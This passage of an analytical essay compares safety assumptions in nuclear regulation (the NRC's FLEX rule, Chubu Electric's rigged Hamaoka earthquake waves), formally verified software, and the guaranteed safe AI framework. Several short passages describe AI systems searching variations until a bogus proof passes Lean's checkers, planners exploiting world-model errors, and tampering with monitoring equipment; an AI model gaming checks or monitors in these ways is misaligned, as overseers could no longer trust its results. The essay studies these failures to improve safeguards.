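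This approach covers accidents that analysts have not listed, provided they leave the plant in roughly the assumed condition. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, it lowers the chance of failure given that the assumptions fail. It relies on the first phase, however. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, where the fuel lasted only a few hours, workers moving pumps across a wrecked site might not have been quick enough. The equipment must also survive whatever disabled the plant.

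That last condition caused a dispute. Along with the order, the NRC told operators to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with current data and methods. The results showed that most sites faced at least one kind of flood larger than their original design covered. In 2016 the NRC's staff drafted a permanent rule that would have required the FLEX plans to work in these recalculated conditions.

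On 24 January 2019, the five commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, requires the equipment to be "reasonably protected" from natural events equivalent to those in the plant's design basis. Suppose a plant's design flood is 6 metres and the recalculated one is 8. A portable pump in a shed at 7 metres satisfies the rule, although the recalculated flood would put it under a metre of water.

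The majority (Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright) relied on the NRC's long-standing restriction on imposing new requirements on plants it has licensed. The agency must show that a change is necessary for adequate protection or worth its cost, and they did not think the staff had shown this for every plant. If the new figures showed a real danger at one site, the NRC could issue an order for that site. Jeff Baran, who dissented with Stephen Burns, objected that even though the NRC had spent years obtaining better figures, plants would be preparing for hazards calculated decades earlier, when the science was much cruder.

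The majority had a reasonable case about uniform rules. At some sites the recalculated flood was only a little rainwater around the doors, and many operators had already adapted their plans to the new hazards. But a voluntary plan is easier to drop than a legal requirement. The argument about cost is much weaker for a portable pump than for a sea wall, since the operator can often store the pump somewhere higher. And if equipment meant for events beyond the design basis is protected only against hazards within it, the event that makes the equipment necessary could also disable it.

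In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to issue final rules by November 2026. This opened the 2019 rule to revision. The order's general aim was to license reactors faster and more cheaply, not to add protection.

### Hamaoka

The Japanese approach, unlike the American one, ties protection to updated hazard estimates. But the operator still calculates these estimates, and at the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, the operator rigged the calculation for years.

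In August 2009, shaking from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake partly exceeded the design values of Unit 5 at the Hamaoka nuclear plant. Unit 5 shook nearly three times as hard as Units 1 to 4, according to *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), an analysis for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power. Chubu Electric, the plant's owner, found that a soft layer deep under the reactor had amplified the waves, much as the ground had at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The regulator at the time approved Unit 5's safety in late 2010, and the unit restarted in February 2011. Three months later the whole plant shut down at the prime minister's request because it lies near the expected source of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough.

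Chubu Electric applied for permission to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. To get it, the company needed a design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Chubu Electric's *基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), its report to the government on the misconduct, describes the method the company had told the NRA it would use to choose this motion.

Part of the calculation simulates a large earthquake as the sum of many small ones spread over the fault. Nobody can know exactly where on each patch of the fault the waves will start, or how their peaks and troughs will line up, so the program fills in these details with random numbers. Different random numbers give a different wave from the same earthquake. The company said that it made 20 waves and calculated each one's response spectrum, a curve showing how strongly the wave would shake structures with different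 natural periods of vibration. It then averaged the 20 curves and measured how far each wave was from the average:

r = d<sub>NS</sub> + d<sub>EW</sub> + d<sub>UD</sub>

The three terms are the differences from the average in the north-south, east-west and vertical directions. The wave with the smallest r became the "representative wave" used in the design. Kamisawa considers even this procedure too rough for a nuclear plant, but it at least prevents the company from choosing a wave because it is weak.

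Chubu Electric's staff got around it in two ways. In the first, used from 2012 at the latest, they produced many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, found the representative wave of each, and chose the set they preferred. In the second, used from 2018, they chose the wave first. They put all the waves, 2,000 in the company's example, into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within a design spectrum already obtained by a simpler method. They picked a suitable wave from these, then selected 19 others so that the chosen wave would be the closest of the 20 to their average.

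An invented example shows how much selection can lower the result. Suppose each wave's strength is a single number, normally distributed with an average of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 150 gal. A representative wave chosen honestly will usually be within about 70 gal of 1,000. Someone who makes 100 sets and takes the lowest representative can expect about 910 gal. Someone who builds a set from the 20 weakest of 2,000 waves gets a representative wave of about 600 gal. A larger pool allows a still lower result, and NEI Magazine, a trade journal, reports that the contractor sometimes had nearly 30,000 waves to choose from. In the example, a pool of that size would allow a representative wave of about 480 gal.

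Chubu Electric wrote in March 2026 that it had not established what a proper calculation would have given, so the real effect is unknown. Its staff were also looking for waves that fitted the existing design, which were not necessarily the weakest available. In 31 of the 225 cases under investigation, they had matched the random numbers to those of a related earthquake model. The company explained that choosing the numbers separately might have made the two models inconsistent, which is at least a technical reason.

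The timing of the second method suggests a motive. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu Electric to include an earthquake on A-17, a fault close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes there could begin at a shallower depth. The company moved the upper limit from a depth of 8 kilometres to 5, which brought the source closer to the reactors. The staff then found that even the first method did not yield a suitable wave. The final figures for A-17 were 1,115 gal horizontally and 535 vertically. Kamisawa guesses that the aim was to avoid going far above the 1,200 and 600 gal already set for that part of the site. If so, the company offset some of the effect of the regulator's stricter assumption through another assumption that the regulator was not checking.

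The selection also defeated the purpose of using two methods, because agreement between them was no longer evidence for either once the staff had discarded every wave that went outside the first method's spectrum. For earthquakes on several faults at once, they allowed waves up to about 1.1 times the spectrum, and they checked the chosen wave with the engineers who designed the plant's equipment before adopting it.

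The NRA could not see any of this in the material it received. That material showed 20 waves and a representative wave that was the closest to their average, so a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. TerraDaily reported that the NRA accepted the estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023.

Chubu Electric's internal checks were no more likely to catch it. The company treated the ground motion as a premise of the design rather than part of it, so the quality controls for design work did not apply. Staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and emails, and a few people reviewed the choice of waves without recording their reasons. From August 2018, people in the department repeatedly pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not describe what the company was doing. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports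 that whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021 and that senior management dismissed their concerns.

The manipulation came to light because someone tipped off the NRA in February 2025. The NRA began questioning the company in May, and at their fourth meeting, in October, it asked for the contractor's original reports, which mentioned the many sets of waves. Chubu Electric admitted the problem to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026. The NRA stopped its review of the plant and ordered a detailed report, as Kim wrote for Reuters. It also began inspecting the company's headquarters. In July, the NRA announced that Chubu Electric had rewritten data in 69 of the 225 cases after the questioning began. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up.

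In September, a committee of outside lawyers reported false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The records were too incomplete to judge the other 17. The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The president and the chairman both resigned. The company withdrew its applications and intends to submit new ones.

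The practice may have begun earlier than the committee could establish. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who says that Chubu Electric began selecting favourable waves after the 2009 earthquake, to avoid an order to strengthen Unit 5. If so, the company responded to an earthquake that exceeded a design limit by manipulating the next limit. The claim rests on that source alone, however, and the company's own documents go back only to about 2012.

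The NRA has not yet announced a penalty. In January it discussed refusing the restart or revoking the plant's installation permit, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

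### Who chooses the assumptions

Chubu Electric committed fraud, whereas TEPCO's use of the 2002 tsunami method was not fraudulent. But both companies needed a favourable hazard estimate to run their reactors, and both had a say in how to produce it. TEPCO could keep using the method that gave the lower wave estimate. The Japan Atomic Power Company altered its descriptions of rock samples in documents about a possible active fault under Unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. The NRA noticed in 2020, and in 2024 it refused to let the reactor restart because the company could not rule out an active fault.

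There are practical reasons to leave the calculation to the operator, which knows the site, can pay for surveys and simulations, and is responsible for the plant's safety. A regulator that did all the work itself would need a much larger staff and would then have to judge its own results. Checking a sample is more feasible, but *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata, reports that the NRA declined in November 2026 when an opposition member of parliament asked it to run its own analysis in such cases.

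日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric now plans to have outside experts audit whether future estimates can be reproduced and whether the choice of representative wave was sound. The Hamaoka estimate would have passed an audit of the 20 final waves alone, so the experts would need to see every wave the contractor produced. A cheaper safeguard would be for the NRA to set the random numbers before the company runs the program. The company could then make only one set of 20 waves for each earthquake, and anyone with the same program could reproduce the representative wave.

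## Formally verified software that failed outside its assumptions

Checking the arithmetic in Chubu Electric's earthquake documents could not reveal that the choice of waves was rigged. Formal verification is stricter, since a computer checks every step of the proof that a program is correct. Verified programs have still failed, mostly where the proof relied on assumptions that nobody had proved.

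### What the theorem covers

Developers who verify a program first write a specification, an exact description of what the program should do. They then prove that the program meets it, and a proof checker, itself a program, tests each step. Ten AI agents built and verified a file-compression library, lean-zip, in this way. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of the main theorems is, in simplified form,

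decompress(compress(d)) = d

for all data d smaller than 1 gigabyte. Testing could never establish this, because there are far too many possible files. Taken alone, though, the theorem would also be true of a useless program that never changed a file at all, and it does not cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor did not produce.

Such a theorem also depends on everything the program runs on. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they took as given, including about 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions, 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that behaves as the model predicts, and a proof checker that checked this proof correctly. The developers also assume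 that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory.

Most verified programs also depend on an operating system and a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. seL4 is itself the core of an operating system, and Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that its team removed the need to trust the compiler by proving separately that the machine code behaves as the C code does. The specification must still be trusted. Heiser points out that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no proof can establish that a specification captures all of them. The team could only prove that the specification has particular properties, for example that the kernel can keep one program's data confidential from another.

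### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to keep the copies consistent. Programmers often make mistakes when implementing such protocols.

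The researchers found 16 bugs in a search that took more than eight months. They read the code and specifications for assumptions that might be false. They also wrote a fuzzer, a program that creates unusual conditions, in this case by duplicating and reordering network messages and interrupting writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

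| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the unverified code that connects the program to the operating system) | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
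| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, although the code at these boundaries was typically only a few hundred lines long.

The gap in IronFleet's specification had done no harm, because the code filtered out repeated requests. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the filter, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew of the gap and did not consider it a bug, since they had never understood their guarantee to cover repeated requests.

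One of Verdi's bugs is hard to classify. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would run out of stack memory while listing the missed requests and crash. Verdi's tools had generated the crashing function from verified code, and its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug, which is one reason the last row of the table is zero.

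The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes. Jones (2017) objected on a system-safety mailing list, in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. The study made no such comparison, so it is good evidence that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols, but not that proof did so with the fewest resources.

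### Proofs that nobody ran

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting data on two kinds of computer. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the fault was in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction on machines that lacked it. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, took the blame in a post on 12 February 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He explained that the machines he had tested on never used that code, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

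Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, published three bugs the same day. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing, then discards the remainder. The formula for unpacking compressed values divides by 2<sup>d</sup>, so it should add 2<sup>d−1</sup>. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) showed that the specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for the compression formula just above it. With d = 4, a compressed zero became 1,664/16, or 104, instead of staying zero.

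The third bug was a false lemma, a step in a proof. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, would each fit in a single bit. Cryspen's default settings made the checker accept proofs in slow modules without checking them, including the module that contained this lemma. The project's documentation still listed that module as fully verified.

None of the three gave users wrong results, because the running code was correct in each case. A completed proof would therefore have exposed the two specification errors, since correct code cannot meet a specification that requires something else. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as a form of redundancy, because verified code can violate a proved property only if it contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one. The redundancy is lost if nobody runs the proof, and it is weaker if one person writes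 both the code and the specification, since someone who misreads a standard may make the same mistake twice.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software counted thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified Amazon library, but says the two projects differ considerably in how they run their proofs and explain their scope.

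### Faults that AI tools found

In April 2026 a programmer used Anthropic's Claude to look for bugs in lean-zip, after deleting the theorems so that evidence of verification would not make the model stop searching. The programmer's blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reports nearly 106 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which no proofs covered.

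Three months later, people using AI tools found faults in Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. This fault let the kernel accept any statement, true or false, but only if a malicious program was already running in the same process.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. A forum post by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. Kumar believed the two bugs had surfaced together by coincidence, but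 could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

A second checker helps greatly if the two fail independently. That is a fair assumption for honest mistakes, which occur at random, but not when someone looks for a proof that gets past both checkers or an AI system tries variations until one succeeds. The search is then a common cause of failure, much as the flood was for the generators at Fukushima Daiichi. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied the relevant part from the kernel. Lean's developers now advise users who might receive dishonest proofs to update both the kernel and nanoda, and plan to invest in more independent checkers.

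The error can also be in the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or by running compiled code, and for one operation on text the two methods gave different answers. This produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and a reader who requested the list for this one would have seen an extra assumption that depended on the compiler.

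### True theorems and failed systems

Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. But radiation, a defective part or a chip running outside its rated conditions can change a stored value. Suppose a program sets a certain bit to 1 when a valve may open, and its developers have proved that this happens only after a pressure check. If a cosmic ray turns the 0 into a 1, the valve opens without the check. The theorem is still true, but the machine no longer behaves like the one in the model. Heiser writes that when the hardware misbehaves, "all bets are off". Dalrymple and colleagues, who want proofs of this kind for AI systems, accept that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and recommend making it possible to monitor those assumptions while the system runs.

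Even with perfect hardware, a software proof may cover only a small part of what people care about. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out malfunctions caused by flaws in the lander's software. They did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely, or that a transistor would not fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures and verification had prevented them all, the failure rate would have been 40 per cent instead of 50. Perseverance landed safely, but a crash caused by a broken part would not have refuted the proof.

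A failure outside a proof's assumptions does not refute the proof, just as a 13-metre wave did not refute the calculation that Fukushima Daiichi could withstand one of 6 metres. Software proofs also come with no margin, like the plant's flood protection and unlike its earthquake protection. A server proved correct on the assumption that the network never duplicates messages may go wrong at the first duplicate, as Chapar's did.

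False assumptions are easier to find and correct in software than in a power station. Most of the false assumptions in these cases were false from the start, as a geological assumption may be, but developers could test them easily. Engineers can't subject a reactor to a real tsunami as a test, but a fuzzer can run millions of tests on a server overnight. Developers can then correct the code and send the new version to every user. Lean's team had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report.

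### What verification eliminated

seL4 has the strongest record to set against these failures. In the configurations that the proofs cover, they rule out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks, according to seL4's overview of them. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, at which rate a kernel of seL4's size would contain at least 10. At a hacking conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited participants to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded. One conference is limited evidence, but the kernel has also been protecting autonomous aircraft for years, and the carmaker NIO has used it in production cars since 2024.

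Fonseca and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language. The study found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to the blog post on lean-zip, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and the study found none in the verified passes that optimise the code.

Bhargavan reports a similar pattern over nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from verified source and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found were in the unverified C, and the developers had to correct a specification twice. Bhargavan helped build the library, but outside programmers have also reviewed and tested the code.

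The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The proofs currently cover seL4 only on a single processor core, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to leave the other cores idle or wait for the multicore proof. AI agents did the proving for lean-zip and may reduce the work, but people still have to decide whether the theorems are the right ones.

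Defenders of verification see bugs at the boundary as a reason to test it. seL4's developers argue that a complete list of assumptions lets people trust a few small pieces of a system instead of many thousands of lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tools on this principle. The tools disturb the network and the disk, give the verifier programs it should reject, and disable parts of a verified program to see whether the proof still passes, which would reveal a gap in the specification. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three they miss is Verdi's stack overflow, which came from an assumption about memory that the proof left implicit.

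## The guaranteed safe AI framework and its world model

A proof about software relies on assumptions about processors, compilers and networks, but a proof that an AI system will not cause harm also needs assumptions about everything the system can affect, which may include machines, markets and people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to express those assumptions as a mathematical model of the world and to prove the system safe relative to that model. Their paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

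Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants must pass exceptionally strict safety certification, and the authors think some AI systems will soon need standards at least as high. They doubt that testing alone can meet such standards, because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

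### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

1. The safety specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computer runs for longer.
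3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it overapproximates them conservatively.

In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that number lies in a permitted range. For example, ψ might be the probability that the system injures nobody within a year, with a permitted range of 0.999999 and above.

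The third condition is the most demanding. A model overapproximates the world if it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. In the earlier braking example, a model in which the car slows by at least 2 metres per second every second covers both the dry road and the icy one. A safety proof for that model holds on either road, but it requires leaving 100 metres to stop where 40 would often do. The model does not have to predict the exact braking force, as long as the force never falls below the assumed minimum.

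But that minimum is also an assumption, and it would be false on a worse road. The civil engineers' 2002 tsunami method was similarly conservative about the fault's position and angles, but hardly at all about the earthquake's magnitude.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if researchers succeeded in building it. One of these, a probabilistic causal model, describes which events cause which others and how likely each is.

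| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
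| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits claims about a system's output alone, such as that a list is in alphabetical order. It can't deal with most kinds of harm, because almost any action hurts someone in some possible world.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts that writing a model by hand may be impossible for a system that deals directly with people, economies or ecosystems. It suggests that AI could write such models as computer programs that humans can read. These models would reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

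Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Andrew Dickson emphasizes this problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A detailed simulation requires detailed knowledge of the starting state, and a Google project that took several years mapped only a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that proofs about AI in the physical world can at most cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

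Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model allow a range of human behaviour, rather than simulate brains, and require the verifier to check the whole range. They would also mix levels of rigour, for example by modelling a system's sensors much more rigorously than the society around it. The guarantee is then only as good as the weakest model the proof relies on.

### Probabilities, sets and Knightian uncertainty

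The framework has several ways to represent what the modellers do not know. Suppose a delivery robot will hit anyone who steps out of a doorway as it passes, and the specification allows at most 6 collisions in 1,000 passes.

If the modellers have two rival models and can judge how likely each is to be right, they can use a probability distribution over the two. In one model someone steps out once in 1,000 passes, and in the other once in 100. With equal weights the average is 5.5 in 1,000, so the robot meets the requirement.

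If the modellers instead have no good reason for those weights, they face Knightian uncertainty, in which no single probability is justified. They can then keep both models as a set and require the robot to meet the limit under each. The worse model gives 10 collisions in 1,000, so the robot fails.

A world model may also leave unspecified the probability that a person steps out of a doorway. The model then allows both possibilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, and the robot has to be safe in either case, so it must slow down at every doorway. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes this approach for human behaviour that is too complex to predict.

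The choice between averages and sets would have mattered for tsunamis. In the earlier invented example of a logic tree, giving the model with great earthquakes off Fukushima a weight of 1 per cent put the sea above 10 metres once in 167,000 years. Under a set-based approach, the answer would be once in 2,000 years if the analysts included that model at all, however unlikely they thought it was. They could still leave the model out, but they could not lower the estimate by giving it a small weight. But a critic can always propose a worse model, and if the modellers include every one, no useful system will pass.

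A large set is also hard to compute with. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, one commenter doubted that anyone could check proofs about such a detailed model, because it is hard to prove anything about a model that takes too much computation to run on many inputs.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this problem through a programme that Dalrymple first directed. The agency had planned to develop specialised AI systems for building and checking models. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped this plan and put more effort into the mathematical tools because general-purpose AI had improved so quickly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, describes the aim as a common modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. The language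 was still under development in May 2026.

### The chance of error at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the world model can enter the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for *n* steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

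This is the chance that the model is right at every step. If *e* is 1 in a million, the policy is safe for 10,000 steps with probability at least 0.99, but the bound falls to 0.37 for a million steps. A system that takes one step per second would reach 10,000 steps in under three hours and a million in under twelve days. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a year, *e* would have to be about 1 in 3 billion.

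The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every error in the model as a safety failure, though many errors would do no harm. But it assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most *e* given that the model has been right at all earlier steps. If *e* is only the average chance of an error at a given step, the errors could be spread so that no two occur in the same run. The probability of an error-free run could then be as low as 1 − *ne*, which is still 0.99 for 10,000 steps but zero for a million.

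The formula takes *e* as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and the obvious way is by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that *e* is no more than 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million steps without an error, under the same conditions as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against relying on conditions staying the same, because powerful AI is likely to create situations that nobody has seen before.

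The system's own choices can also make *e* larger than the tests suggest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on learned world models, points out that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model badly overrates 1 plan in 1,000, and the plans it overrates look better than all the others. Testers who try plans at random find an error rate of 0.1 per cent. A planner that compares 1,000 plans and picks the best-looking one has a 63 per cent chance of picking an overrated plan. Chubu Electric's staff deliberately searched thousands of simulated earthquake waves for a suitable one, but a planner can exploit a model's errors without anyone intending it. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use.

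### A model that is wrong from the start

Other errors are there from the start rather than arising step by step. One example is the limit on earthquake magnitude in the tsunami method that TEPCO used for Fukushima Daiichi.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a world model is wrong from the start in a way that makes the policy unsafe. Otherwise, as before, it has a 1 in a million chance of going wrong at each step.

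| Steps | Bound with step-by-step errors only | Bound with a 1% chance of an initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The paper suggests deploying AI systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each new one. Shortening the run almost eliminates the errors that accumulate, but does not change the 1 per cent. This approach helps with an initial error only if the new check uses a better model, or if the error does no harm until a rare event occurs and the run ends before that event.

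A long record of safe operation may provide little evidence about whether the initial assumptions were wrong. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that dangerous tsunamis strike a plant once every 1,000 years on average or never. After 40 years without one, the probability of the dangerous case has fallen only from 50 to 49 per cent. An AI system acts far more often than tsunamis strike a coast, so ordinary errors in its world model should show up much sooner, but errors about rare situations may not.

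Copies of an AI system would share an initial error, so one event could make them all fail before their operators had learned from the first failure.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a computer consider many theories of the world and block any action that is too dangerous under at least one sufficiently plausible theory. This would not require anyone to know which world model is right.

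They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the majority can outweigh the one who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, it cannot underestimate the danger, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. The committee should ignore members whose theories have become too implausible.

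Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' theorem raises the weights of theories that predict the data well. A theory stays on the committee if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) on the committee

This holds for every action at every time, as long as α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, α must be below 1 in 20,000. If the designers give the true theory a lower prior weight, they must keep a larger number of unlikely theories, which makes the system more cautious.

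The researchers tried this in a simple game. At each turn a simulated agent chose one of ten options and received a reward, but the game "exploded" if the reward exceeded a threshold. The agent started with 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all weighted equally. It played 10,000 games of up to 25 turns under each of several safety filters.

With a very small α, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was large, and the filter usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing one. At values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that averaged the theories. Even when a filter used the true rule, many games had explosions if it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Taking that chance 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion,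 much as small errors accumulate in (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

Pessimism can also help when data cannot show which theory of harm is right. One theory might define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the monitoring equipment records. As long as the equipment works, the two make the same predictions, so the evidence fits both equally well. Both stay in the set of theories the filter consults if they started with enough weight. If the right theory counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the filter can block the first attempt.

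### If the true theory is missing

The 1,024 rules that the agent considered always included the one that defined the rewards, so the game did not test what happens if the true theory is missing. If it is missing, the guarantee no longer holds, because α must be positive but smaller than the true theory's prior weight, which is zero.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coin. The coin is fair, but the only two theories with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The weights keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Suppose the probability of heads is 90 per cent under the first theory and 10 per cent under the second. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten tails would be quite ordinary,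 but it would make the odds 3.5 billion to one in favour of the second theory. If heads means harm, the combined estimate of the chance of harm would then be about 10 per cent, when the true chance is 50 per cent.

When the observations are independent and come from a constant source, the weight usually concentrates on the available theories closest to the truth. But closeness here means how well a theory predicts all the data, and nearly all the data may come from harmless events. Suppose every available theory of an ocean trench sets a maximum magnitude of 8.6. One of them may gain almost all the weight by describing small and medium earthquakes very accurately. Choosing the most pessimistic theory would not help, because all of them rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

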